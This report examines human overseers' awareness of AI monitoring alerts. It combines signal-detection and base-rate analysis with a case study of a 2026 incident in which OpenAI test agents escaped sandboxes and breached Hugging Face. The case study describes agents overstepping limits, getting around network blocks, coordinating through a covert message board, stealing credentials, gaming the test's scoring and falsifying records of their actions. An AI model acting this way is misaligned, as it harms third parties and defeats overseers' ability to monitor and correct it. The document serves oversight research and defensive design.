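# Human overseers' situation awareness when AI monitoring alerts arrive amid benign noise

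## Alerts, false alarms and situation awareness

Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is happening in a changing situation, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The term came from military aviation. From the 1990s, researchers who study how people work with machines applied it to air traffic controllers, nurses and power station operators. People in these jobs depend on instrument alarms, many of which have harmless causes. Someone who spends a shift answering harmless alarms may lose track of what is happening, and may mistake a real emergency for another harmless alarm.

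This old problem now arises in two new settings involving artificial intelligence. In the first, AI software watches, for example, a computer network, a hospital patient or a chemical plant, and notifies a person when something looks wrong. In the second, companies let AI agents (programs built on language models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line) work with little supervision, while separate software scans the record of their actions and flags whatever looks suspicious. In both settings, the watching software is called a monitor and its message is called an alert, or an alarm in plants and hospitals.

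An overseer is the person responsible for noticing when a system is going wrong and for stopping or correcting it. Many overseers are reviewers, who read and judge alerts. A reviewer usually begins with triage, a quick judgement to close the alert, queue it or escalate it to someone with more time, knowledge or authority. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes overseers who are experts in the field where the AI operates from oversight specialists trained in how AI fails. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

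### Three levels of awareness

Mica Endsley, the engineer whose model dominates the field, divided situation awareness into perception, comprehension and projection. An invented case shows the difference. A software company asks an AI agent to fix a failing test. Partway through, a monitor raises an alert because the agent has opened a file of passwords. Coding agents do this often, usually because the program they are fixing needs a password to run, so most of these alerts are benign noise, meaning alerts or unusual events with a harmless cause. This time, the agent also sends a compressed file to an address outside the company two minutes after the alert.

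A reviewer at the first level of awareness has noticed both events. At the second level, she has connected them and concluded that the passwords may have leaked, because the test does not need them and nobody asked for a file to leave the company. At the third, she foresees that whoever received the file could log in to the customer database tonight, so stopping the agent is not enough and someone must change the passwords now.

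Benign noise can impair situation awareness early in this sequence. A reviewer who has closed forty password alerts this week may read the forty-first accurately but never look for the outgoing file, because the alert does not mention it. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023), which proposes a monitor for unfair AI outputs, describes a similar range of possible benefits. At the least, users realise that something needs their attention and check the output. At best, after some experience with the monitor, they can predict where the system will go wrong. The paper presents these benefits as hopes and does not claim to have demonstrated them.

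Researchers still disagree about whether situation awareness is a single thing. Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, report one critic's view that it is "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities", and they note a rival school that locates awareness in the whole system of people and tools instead of in one person's head. Another old objection is that the concept is circular, because investigators infer a loss of awareness from an operator's bad response and then use that loss to explain the response. This objection is fair for many accident reports, but it is much weaker where someone has measured awareness separately from the outcome.

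### How researchers measure it

The best-supported way to measure situation awareness is to freeze a simulation, and the standard version is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Researchers stop the exercise at moments the participant cannot predict and ask questions at each of Endsley's levels. In the password case, they might ask which files the agent has opened, whether its task requires them, and what it could reach next. They then score the answers against those of experts who know the full situation.

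Moens and colleagues examined 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies and found more evidence for the validity of SAGAT than for any of the other 37 tools they counted. SAGAT detected a theoretically predicted difference in awareness between two conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as its designers intended. This scoring treats agreement with the theory as success, so it cannot show that the theory is right. There is much less evidence on reliability. In one study of nursing students, a statistic for the questions' internal consistency ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, where 0.7 is the customary minimum.

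Researchers cannot freeze a live network or a patient's care to ask questions. Writing the questions also requires a close analysis of the task, and reviews disagree about whether the freezes disturb performance. In an alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method, researchers ask one question at a time while work continues and record how long each answer takes. The method detected predicted differences in only 64% of studies, and in six of 15 studies it harmed performance or added to workload. Participants can also postpone a question until they are ready. This is a problem for research on alert overload, because people will tend to answer in quiet minutes, leaving the overloaded ones unmeasured.

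Self-rating is easier to administer, since participants just score their own awareness on a scale after the exercise. Most studies in the reviews found no significant correlation between the most common self-rating scale and the question-based methods, and the ratings seem to track confidence and workload instead. They also depend on the outcome, as people who did well remember having understood the situation. Participants also cannot report missing something they never noticed, as with the reviewer who never saw the outgoing file.

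Many studies time how long people take to detect a problem or count how many problems they detect. These measures are attractive because organisations can get them from their ordinary logs. Moens and colleagues object that using performance as a stand-in for awareness wrongly assumes that awareness directly causes performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, did find a moderate positive association between the two. But a reviewer who escalates every alert within seconds will have an excellent detection time without understanding any of the alerts. Data latency, the time between an event and its appearance on the overseer's display or log, also distorts detection times. If the record of the outgoing file reaches the screen 20 minutes late and the reviewer reacts in five minutes, the detection time measured from the event will be 25 minutes.

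### Telling harm from noise

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, describes more exactly what a reviewer or monitor does. Every event produces some amount of evidence of harm. Harmful events tend to produce more than harmless ones, but the two ranges overlap, so the observer needs a threshold for calling an event harmful. Wherever the threshold is, some harmless events will fall above it (false positives) and some harmful ones below it (false negatives).

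Two separate quantities govern the result. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply them to people who look for errors in AI outputs. Sensitivity is how well the person can tell an error from a correct output. Response bias is the person's tendency to report an error given a certain amount of evidence. If the evidence from harmful and harmless events follows two bell curves of equal width, the standard measure of sensitivity is

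d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-positive rate),

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. Telling reviewers to escalate whenever in doubt moves the threshold. It produces more hits and more false positives, and leaves d′ where it was. A display that puts the outgoing file next to the password alert can raise d′ itself.

The distinction helps make sense of conflicting results. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes people who rely too much on automated systems and let wrong outputs through, and others who trust the systems too little and override correct ones. Training and confidence scores have helped in some studies and not in others. An intervention that only makes people more suspicious should look good in a test with many errors and bad in a test with few. Langer and colleagues also point out that someone has to choose a standard of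 unfairness before anyone can count hits. The same applies to agents, since whether opening the password file was itself a violation depends on what the company allowed.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) build signal detection into a general framework for human oversight. They treat monitoring as a search for cues and say it succeeds only if three conditions are met. The cues must be available, meaning accessible, observable and timely. The overseer must detect them, which poor interfaces, short display times and lapses of attention can prevent. The overseer must also interpret them correctly, which depends on experience, prior beliefs and how serious they think a mistake would be.

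Detection corresponds roughly to Endsley's first level and interpretation to the other two. Availability has no counterpart because it concerns the system rather than the person's mind. It is the framework's most useful addition for anyone studying alerts. On this account, monitoring degrades when cues are hidden, delayed or scattered across systems. If the outgoing file appears only in a network log that the reviewer has no permission to open, she cannot reach the second level of awareness, however vigilant she is.

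The framework also distinguishes real-time oversight from "systemic" oversight, in which overseers look at patterns over days or weeks. A reviewer closing password alerts is doing real-time oversight, but a colleague who notices that 99 in 100 of those alerts are harmless and has the alert rule rewritten may do more good at the systemic level. Even a well-informed overseer needs the authority, the skill and a workable means to intervene.

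We do not know how much the framework improves detection. Gaube and colleagues turned it into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. It is useful to find this risk at the design stage, but that does not show whether people using the template catch more errors. According to the framework's own discussion, real-time oversight may not be feasible at all for systems of many interacting agents.

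### Rare harm and the arithmetic of alerts

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alerts when harm is rare. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day, of which 10 are harmful. The base rate, the share of monitored events that are harmful, is 0.01%. If the monitor flags 9 of the 10 harmful sessions and 1% of the rest, it produces about 1,000 false alerts a day and 9 true ones. These numbers are illustrative, but developers have published false-alarm counts for real agent monitors.

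One per cent of 99,990 harmless sessions is about 1,000. The reviewers therefore receive about 1,009 alerts, of which 9 are true. Precision, the share of alerts that are true, is about 0.9%. In general, with base rate b, catch rate m and false-positive rate f,

precision = mb / (mb + f(1 − b)).

When b is tiny, harmless sessions account for almost all of the denominator. At ten minutes per alert, reading every alert takes about 168 hours a day, or 21 eight-hour shifts.

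Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% greatly reduces the workload, to about 109 alerts and 18 hours. But precision rises to only about 8%, so eleven alerts in twelve are still false. For half the alerts to be true, the monitor could wrongly flag only one harmless session in about 11,000.

To keep catching 9 in 10 harmful sessions with a tenth of the false positives, an engineer needs a better monitor, with a d′ of about 4.4 instead of 3.6. Under the equal bell curves, tightening the old monitor's threshold also cuts the false-positive rate to 0.1%, but the monitor then catches seven harmful sessions instead of nine.

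| Monitor | Harmful sessions caught (of 10) | False alerts a day | Precision | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1% false positives | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% | 168 hours |
| Better monitor, 0.1% false positives | 9 | about 100 | 8.3% | 18 hours |
| Original with a stricter threshold, 0.1% false positives | 7 | about 100 | 6.5% | 18 hours |

Researchers have tested the cry-wolf effect, a slower or weaker response to true alerts after many false ones, on hospital and air traffic alarms. The effect may be partly a reasonable response to how rare true alerts are. With about 111 false alerts for every true one, a reviewer who considers a needless escalation as bad as a missed harm should escalate only when the evidence is at least 111 times likelier under harm than under innocence. Such a reviewer would correctly close nearly every alert. The habit is dangerous because the two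 mistakes are seldom equally bad. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless escalation, the required ratio drops to about 0.11, and the reviewer should escalate anything without strong evidence of innocence. Reviewers learn how common false alerts are on every shift, but they may see the consequences of a miss only once in a career, or never.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's judgement without enough checking, including its judgement that nothing is wrong. The AI Act warns of it, as *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) points out. A reviewer may dismiss an alert because the monitor gave it a low severity score, or may assume that the agent did nothing else because no further alerts arrived. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes the central worry of older automation research as a trade-off between this bias and doing everything oneself. In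 the example, it takes 21 people just to read every alert, and the 98,991 sessions without an alert still go unread, including the harmful one that the monitor missed.

### From alert to escalation

An alert prevents nothing until someone acts on it. The chance that a harmful session reaches a person who can stop it is therefore

overall detection = monitor's catch rate × chance that the reviewer escalates a true alert.

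If the monitor catches 90% of harmful sessions and the reviewer escalates 70% of the true alerts, the overall detection rate is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, or 63%. Of ten harmful sessions a day, on average one raises no alert and 2.7 raise an alert that the reviewer doesn't escalate. A perfect monitor would increase overall detection only to 70%, while a reviewer who escalated 90% of true alerts would increase it to 81%.

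The second factor has to be measured on the alerts this monitor raises, because planted test cases that are easier than real ones will inflate it. A designer also can't assume that changing one factor will leave the other unchanged. If the original monitor's threshold is loosened until it catches 95% of harmful sessions, the bell curves imply about 2,500 false alerts a day instead of 1,000. If the heavier load lowers the reviewer's rate from 0.70 to 0.66, it cancels the entire gain from the looser threshold.

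The reviewer's 0.7 can result from two different failures. She may open only 70% of the alerts and judge those perfectly, or open all of them and misread three in ten of the true ones. The first is mostly a problem of staffing and volume, and the second of knowledge, context and display. Suppose the company has ten reviewers for the original monitor's 1,009 alerts, and together they can read 480 in eight hours. If they pick alerts at random, overall detection cannot exceed about 43%, even with flawless judgement. More training would not raise that limit, but detection might improve a lot if the queue put the alerts most likely to be true first.

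Investigators can often tell the cases apart from the logs if the system records when a reviewer opened an alert, what the screen showed then and why she closed it. An entry that says only "closed" is not enough, since someone may have cleared a hundred alerts at once without reading any. Some closures fit neither category. If the reviewer opened the password alert at 10:02, found nothing wrong and closed it, and the record of the outgoing file arrived at 10:20, she read the alert correctly given the information she had. In that case, the system should deliver the network log sooner or reopen the alert when the late record arrives.

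## The 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incident: alerts that were investigated but did not stop the tests

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability at OpenAI and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had already investigated alerts about the same kind of test on June 27, when they let the run continue, and on July 5, when they paused testing for about two days. The *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which the company published in August, gives a timeline of what staff noticed and did. It includes a lot of detail about the signals but very little about the responders' reasons, which mostly have to be inferred.

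The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an agent to break into a practice program through one specified weakness. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, sealed environments that should have kept them away from the internet and from each other. The main opening in the sandboxes was an internal Artifactory server, from which agents could install software packages. In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said it had left off the safeguards that stop its commercial models from hacking in order to measure the most the models could do.

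### The signals of May and June

On May 12, an agent in a training run left a note on the package server asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, creating a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. By May 26, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the server. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed agents going online without permission.

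That team had perception, the first of Endsley's three levels of awareness. OpenAI doesn't identify the team or say what it concluded, so we can't judge whether it reached the second level, comprehension. Evidently nobody closed the route, because agents used the server to reach an outside address again on June 4 and were still trading methods on the message board on June 26.

On June 27, a cybersecurity monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a methodical check of which services on a network will accept a connection, in the research environment. Intruders use port sweeps to find a way further in, but security testers also run them for legitimate reasons. OpenAI's responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. On-call staff then advised that the run did not need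 to stop.

The responders investigated well, identifying the right test, the right server and the two most important facts. But their comprehension still had a gap. Agents had taken administrator rights on the server the evening before and created two administrator accounts, and OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone checked for that. The clearer failure was in projection, the third level of situation awareness. The agents had found each other across supposedly separate sandboxes and were already moving through the network, so they were likely to go further. Two days later they could run their own commands on the server, and a week later their traffic brought it down.

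Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted this alert, and CyberScoop stressed that OpenAI took the server offline only after it had failed. The on-call staff's decision to let the test continue would have been reasonable if the containment had been sound. The sweep was inside the research environment, a sandbox is meant to let agents misbehave without doing damage, and stopping a large run wastes expensive computation. But the team in late May had seen agents get out onto the internet, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the on-call staff knew.

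Stopping this run might not have prevented the breach, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to runs launched on July 7 or later. An escalation on June 27 would have helped mainly if it had led someone to fix the containment before those runs began. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### The outage and the restart

The package server became unavailable late on July 4, and OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert the next day. This time the responders found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised storage areas and scripts that could run commands, which together meant someone had administrator control. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By early on July 6 they had a rebuilt server running without the shared password that agents had exploited. They also reported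 the weakness to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

The responders seem to have concluded that they had a compromised server with a security vulnerability, which they fixed quickly. However, OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at the time that the message board existed, or understand why communication between agents mattered. They therefore failed at the first level of awareness of the board, and consequently at the other two, because they couldn't consider what a group of cooperating agents would do next without knowing that the group existed.

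This ignorance mattered because the right repair depended on the missing information. Closing one hole stops one method of attack but does not change a model that has learned in training to look for other agents on the package server. According to OpenAI, the agents that recreated the board on July 8 ran on a model trained while the old board and the old internet route were open.

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, later spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) dates the first agents in their data to about 21:00 UTC on July 7. OpenAI's chronology puts agents on the public internet about three hours later, at 00:06 on July 8. By that afternoon, the agents were leaving each other messages again. OpenAI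 told METR that the switch to a new server had erased the old messages from the live system, so anyone who looked there on July 7 would have seen no messages.

### From the break-in to the link with Hugging Face

METR counted roughly 1,200 agents that used the new main board by July 13. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, or about 200 every half hour. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

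In its account, OpenAI mentions no alert of its own between July 5 and July 19. It does report that on July 9 its network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, and that the agent then got around them. A blocked connection from a sealed sandbox is an obvious reason to raise an alert. Either no monitor raised one, or OpenAI left it out of the account.

Even someone reading the traffic would have had trouble understanding it. OpenAI said in July that the agents had broken in to get the test's solutions, but METR found that they mostly wanted to learn how the test was scored. They had worked out within hours how to generate passing answers, but assumed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have just submitted the answers. A reviewer who thought they were stealing solutions would have misjudged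 what they were likely to do next, including trying to falsify the records of their own actions.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company "in its capacity as a Hugging Face customer" to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data (quoted in Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

Hugging Face had described a swarm of autonomous agents that appeared to run on a security-research tool, and OpenAI had found its own agents in control of a server less than two weeks earlier. Someone who knew both facts might have suspected a connection, so this was a failure of comprehension, at least for OpenAI as a whole. But Hugging Face didn't know which model was responsible, and the person who wrote to Hugging Face may never have heard about the events of July 5.

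The alert that finally led responders to stop the tests came at 12:03 UTC on July 19. It flagged unusual requests about accounts and permissions, made under the package server's roles. Responders connected it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, including some for the monitoring tool's own sensors, and took control of an underlying machine. The responders perceived the problem and understood it well enough to act, but not soon enough to prevent this.

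They still saw no connection with Hugging Face. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. The company had already cancelled two of them during its own response, and its investigators had found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's server. OpenAI's July statement says that its security team discovered the anomalous activity internally. This is true of the July 19 alert, but part of the evidence needed to understand that alert was in Hugging Face's logs. Gaube and colleagues would call this a failure of availability, because closer attention inside OpenAI would not have produced those logs.

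### What one group knew and the next did not

OpenAI's account is detailed enough to compare what the different groups knew. "Not stated" means that OpenAI's account leaves the point open.

| Group | Agents' message board | Unauthorised internet access | Administrator control of the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, late May | Saw it | Saw it | Had not happened yet |
| On-call responders, June 27 | Found it | Not stated, though they found agents moving through the network | Happened the evening before; not stated whether they knew |
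| Responders and leaders, July 5–7 | Leaders did not know of it | Not stated | Found it |
| Responders, July 19–20 | Found it and disabled 311 storage areas used for it | Found it | Found it |

The people who responded on June 27 knew about the message board, but eight days later the leaders in charge of incident response did not. Communication failed between people who were each doing a fair job, and it would be a mistake to attribute this to alert fatigue. OpenAI does not report how many alerts its staff were handling in June or July, so readers cannot tell whether they were overloaded.

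A more likely explanation, though this is inference, is that the investigators stopped each time they had answered the question they started with. On June 27 they wanted to know who was scanning the network, and on July 5 they wanted to know why the server had failed and who had got into it. Neither investigation required anyone to collect what earlier teams had seen. In the previous section's terms, the responders were doing real-time oversight, but nobody was doing systemic oversight.

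OpenAI now plans to centralise its incident response, specify which teams must take part when a model misbehaves, and settle who has the authority to pause an evaluation. That authority may have been unclear in June, since the account says only that on-call staff "advised" against stopping, not who decided.

### Why a hacking test gives an intrusion a harmless explanation

OpenAI does not explain the June 27 advice. The most natural explanation, again an inference, is that the alert reported an attack where OpenAI had asked for attacks.

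An alert is informative to the extent that it is more likely when something is wrong than when nothing is. Most security alerts therefore lose much of their value inside a hacking test, where permitted activity can also trigger them. Suppose a port sweep occurs in half of all intrusions into an ordinary office network and on one harmless day in a thousand. The sweep is then 500 times more likely under an intrusion, so the alert should raise a responder's estimate of the chance of an intrusion from 1% to about 83%. Now suppose that in a hacking test, a sweep occurs in half of the runs in which agents escape and in a quarter of the runs in which they stay within bounds. The same alert should then raise a 1% estimate to only about 2%. These numbers are invented, but any realistic ones would show the same pattern.

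To restore that value, responders need a different cue that a well-behaved agent in a hacking test would rarely produce. Telling them to be more suspicious would not be enough. METR reports that ExploitGym's instructions told agents to use only the specified weakness in their assigned target, and that OpenAI intended the agents to be isolated from one another. Attacking the target is therefore part of the test, but writing to agents in other sandboxes or using the package server to move through the network is not, which makes those actions a fairly clear cue.

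This makes the response on June 27 puzzling, because the responders had found exactly this cue. After tracing the activity to a test, they probably took its source as sufficient reassurance. But an alert can come from a test and still show behaviour that the test does not permit.

The people investigating the alerts may also have been used to agents breaking rules. OpenAI describes cheating as common in training and evaluation. Most of it involves finding answers on public websites or in old versions of a program, and the company says cheating is often hard to distinguish from a clever shortcut. Impossible tasks make the cheating worse. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If most odd behaviour turns out to be an agent looking for an answer it shouldn't have, a message board can look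 like another case of that. This kind of benign noise is hard to remove by improving the monitor, because the monitor is correctly detecting rule-breaking that usually doesn't matter.

### How Hugging Face detected the intrusion

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted triage with detecting the intrusion. A language model sorts through the company's security records to separate real signals from what the company calls "the daily noise". The system flagged the intrusion because several signals fitted together, although no single alert revealed it. This step of connecting signals was missing at OpenAI between May and July.

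Hugging Face also had an easier problem, because it had not asked anyone to attack its production servers, so an agent taking them over had no innocent explanation. Its detection was not especially fast. Agents first extracted private information early on Saturday, July 11, and had reached several internal clusters by the time Hugging Face shut them out on Monday, July 13. The company doesn't say when the first signal appeared or when a person read it. It says it has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response. It also doesn't give a false-alarm rate for its triage system.

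Its staff then used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct the timeline in hours. The company says such work would usually take days. The commercial models that staff tried first had refused to process the attack records, because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. METR's researchers had similar trouble with OpenAI's cyber filters until OpenAI gave them access without the filters. In both cases the filters treated investigation as an attack, the opposite of the error that OpenAI's staff seem to have made in June.

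### The thirty-minute rule

OpenAI responded to the incident mainly by extending its use of chain-of-thought monitoring, which it had previously used mostly on its internal coding agents. In this kind of monitoring, software reads the reasoning a model writes as it works, along with its actions, and looks for signs of deception, data theft, attempts to bypass security and similar behaviour. The company aims to cover every workload in which a model has access to tools.

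OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after the monitor flags concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive. The company is also working on a way to terminate evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

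The second limit reverses the burden of proof. The June 27 run continued because nobody had established a need to stop it. Under the new rule, a run stops unless somebody establishes that it is safe to continue. This is an improvement for complicated incidents, in which responders are most likely to be unsure.

On July 19, for example, the pause would have come at 12:33 if someone had paged the teams immediately and they had failed to clear the alert. Even if the notification had taken its full half hour, the pause would have come at 13:03, before the agents read the 956 passwords and keys at 14:43. However, it isn't clear that the rule would have applied, because OpenAI sets it out for its chain-of-thought monitors and the July 19 alert came from a conventional security tool.

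The rule also depends on what "false positive" means. If it means any alert caused by an authorised test, the June 27 responders could have cleared theirs in good conscience, but not if it means that the agents stayed within their permitted bounds. OpenAI is drafting a list of behaviours that require escalation, including attempts to get round boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents or runs. If the staff on call had applied that list, they would have escalated the June 27 alert under either definition.

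The rule wastes the most time when most flags are false. Suppose a monitor sends 40 severe pages a week, of which two are true, and responders can clear 30 of the 38 false ones within half an hour each. They must pause work for the other ten, eight of which are false. At four hours a pause, the company loses 32 hours of running time a week to false alarms. If responders can clear only half of the false pages, it loses 76 hours to 19 needless pauses. Responding to the pages also takes each of the three teams up to 20 hours a week, some of it at night.

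The rule may well be worthwhile despite the lost time. In the first case, it causes four needless pauses for each justified one, so it does more good than harm if missing a true flag is worse than losing 16 hours of running time. After the July breach, OpenAI had to rebuild a whole cluster of machines, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the research model responsible. Most true flags would lead to nothing so serious, however, and a fair estimate of the benefit should average over the minor ones too.

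What worries me more about such a rule is how people may adapt to it. -->

 

A research team that keeps losing half a day to false alarms will press for quicker clearances, and people may start to read "conclusively" as "probably". Engineers can also classify fewer alerts as severe. Either change would put the burden of proof back where it was in June without changing the written rule.

Half an hour is also a short time to understand agents like these. METR's three researchers had more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and had to delegate most of the reading to AI helpers. The helpers made errors that the researchers did not notice for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. Clearing one flag is much easier than reconstructing a week of activity, but a responder who relies on an AI summary to clear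 it within 30 minutes could be misled in the same ways.

### The claim of a day's warning

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring, had it been running, would have paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". The dates make this plausible. The first confirmed disclosure of private information from a Hugging Face server came at 04:38 UTC on July 11. Agents had reached the internet about 76 hours earlier and restarted their message board about 60 hours before the disclosure. A monitor that detected either event promptly would have given two or three days' warning.

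Reading the agents' reasoning would also have helped. METR quotes one agent as saying "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", and found that agents joined the attack while recognising that it was outside their task. They tried to falsify records of their actions but showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, adds in a summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Software that monitors reasoning should be good at detecting agents like these.

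Still, a day's warning would not have protected everyone. On July 9, about 44 hours before the Hugging Face disclosure, agents ran code in another organisation's system on Modal, a cloud computing service. A page arriving 25 hours before the Hugging Face breach would have been consistent with OpenAI's claim but too late for that organisation.

OpenAI publishes no data for the claim. It does not describe a replay of the July records, give a detection rate or say how many other pages the monitor would have sent. The missing page count is the most serious omission. METR says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. If there were 20,000, and the monitor falsely flagged one in 200 as severe, staff would have had to pick out the important page from 100 false ones in a few days. OpenAI also developed its expanded monitoring after studying the incident, and a system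 usually does better on the case that prompted it than on new ones.

OpenAI and METR also disagree about whether the tampering affected the records. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which agents had made the recorded result of an action differ from the real one. The changes were small, obvious tests, and the agents' preparations for them were visible in the transcripts, but METR could not rule out subtler cases.

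METR and Redwood did not check the paging claim. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies, and they did not see the company's report before publication. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR and Redwood's report, although METR says that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to the conclusions. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected to these terms and called for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air accidents. The objection seems fair for the questions this incident raises about alerts, because the agreement excluded almost all of them.

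Even a timely page would have needed the right response. People investigated the June 27 alert the same day, two weeks before the breach. A convincing test of the new system would therefore include the responders. OpenAI could run the monitor over every agent from July 7 to July 11, including harmless ones, and send the resulting pages to on-call staff without telling them which pages matter.

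## Automated monitors of AI agents and the false alarms they send to reviewers

The chain-of-thought monitor that OpenAI extended after the Hugging Face breach is a language model. It can read nearly every session, which no team of people could do, but it also flags a lot of harmless work as misconduct.

### How a monitor turns a transcript into an alert

An agent's session leaves a transcript containing the task, the agent's written reasoning, the commands it ran and their results. The monitoring system pastes this transcript into a prompt for a second model. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for such monitors, includes a simple prompt of this kind. It describes the behaviour to look for, reward hacking (raising the measured score without doing the intended task), and requires the second model to reply with some written reasoning and a number from 0 to 100. Ordinary code can then add an alert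 to a reviewer's queue if the number is above a threshold.

It is risky to treat the monitor's score as a probability, even though it looks like one. With the *RH-Detect* prompt, the monitor estimates how likely it is that "the user would want you to flag this", so its score mixes the evidence against the agent with a guess about the user's tolerance for false alarms. An engineer therefore has to choose the alert threshold by running the monitor on transcripts that people have labelled and counting its mistakes. Rewording the prompt can have the same effect as moving the threshold.

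A monitor's accuracy also depends on what it can read. METR (2025) tested monitors on MALT, its collection of 10,919 agent transcripts, with and without the agents' reasoning. Access to the reasoning made little difference for detecting reward hacking, probably because an agent that cheats has to do so somewhere in its code. It was essential for detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, because a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the agent meant to give it. Sandbagging may therefore be harder to detect in GPT-6 Astra, which is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, according to OpenAI's system card. OpenAI has nevertheless extended its monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost".

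### Coverage and delay at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI built its monitor first for the coding agents its own staff use. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), the company says a frontier reasoning model reviews about 99.9% of this traffic, with a delay of about 30 minutes.

At the invented company with 100,000 sessions a day, the unmonitored 0.1% would be 100 sessions. If these were a random selection, they would include only about one in a thousand of the harmful sessions. If they all came from one tool that nobody had connected to the monitor, the coverage figure would be the same, but they could include everything that agents did with that tool.

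Because of the delay, the monitor reviews what an agent has already done. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, both monitor internal coding agents after a session ends. Citing an analysis by researchers at Oxford and SaferAI, Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's risk score can arrive after colleagues have reviewed a code change or merged it into the shared program. If OpenAI's newer thirty-minute rule applied to the coding monitor, the responders' thirty minutes would start only after this delay.

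Human reviewers see a very small part of the traffic. Anthropic passes transcripts through several layers of automated checks, and its staff read roughly 30 summaries a week. In ordinary code review, a separate check, the reviewer also receives the agent's explanation of its work and tends to accept the intention stated there. This resembles automation bias, except that the judgement comes from the system under review.

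### Three thousand false alarms for two thousand catches

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026), Hall and Thompson reran METR's tests with newer models. They gave the MALT transcripts to GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, using a prompt close to METR's original. They then compared the models' verdicts with the human labels. When the threshold was set so that 5% of harmless transcripts raised an alert, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking and that there were 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

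That is a precision of 40%, which many reviewers would be glad to have, but precision depends as much on how common the misconduct is as on the auditor. The formula for precision gives the following results for an auditor that catches 98% of reward hacking and wrongly flags 5% of everything else.

| Share of sessions with reward hacking | False alarms per 2,000 real catches |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 900 |
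| 3.3% | about 3,000 |
| 2% | 5,000 |
| 0.01% | about 1,020,000 |

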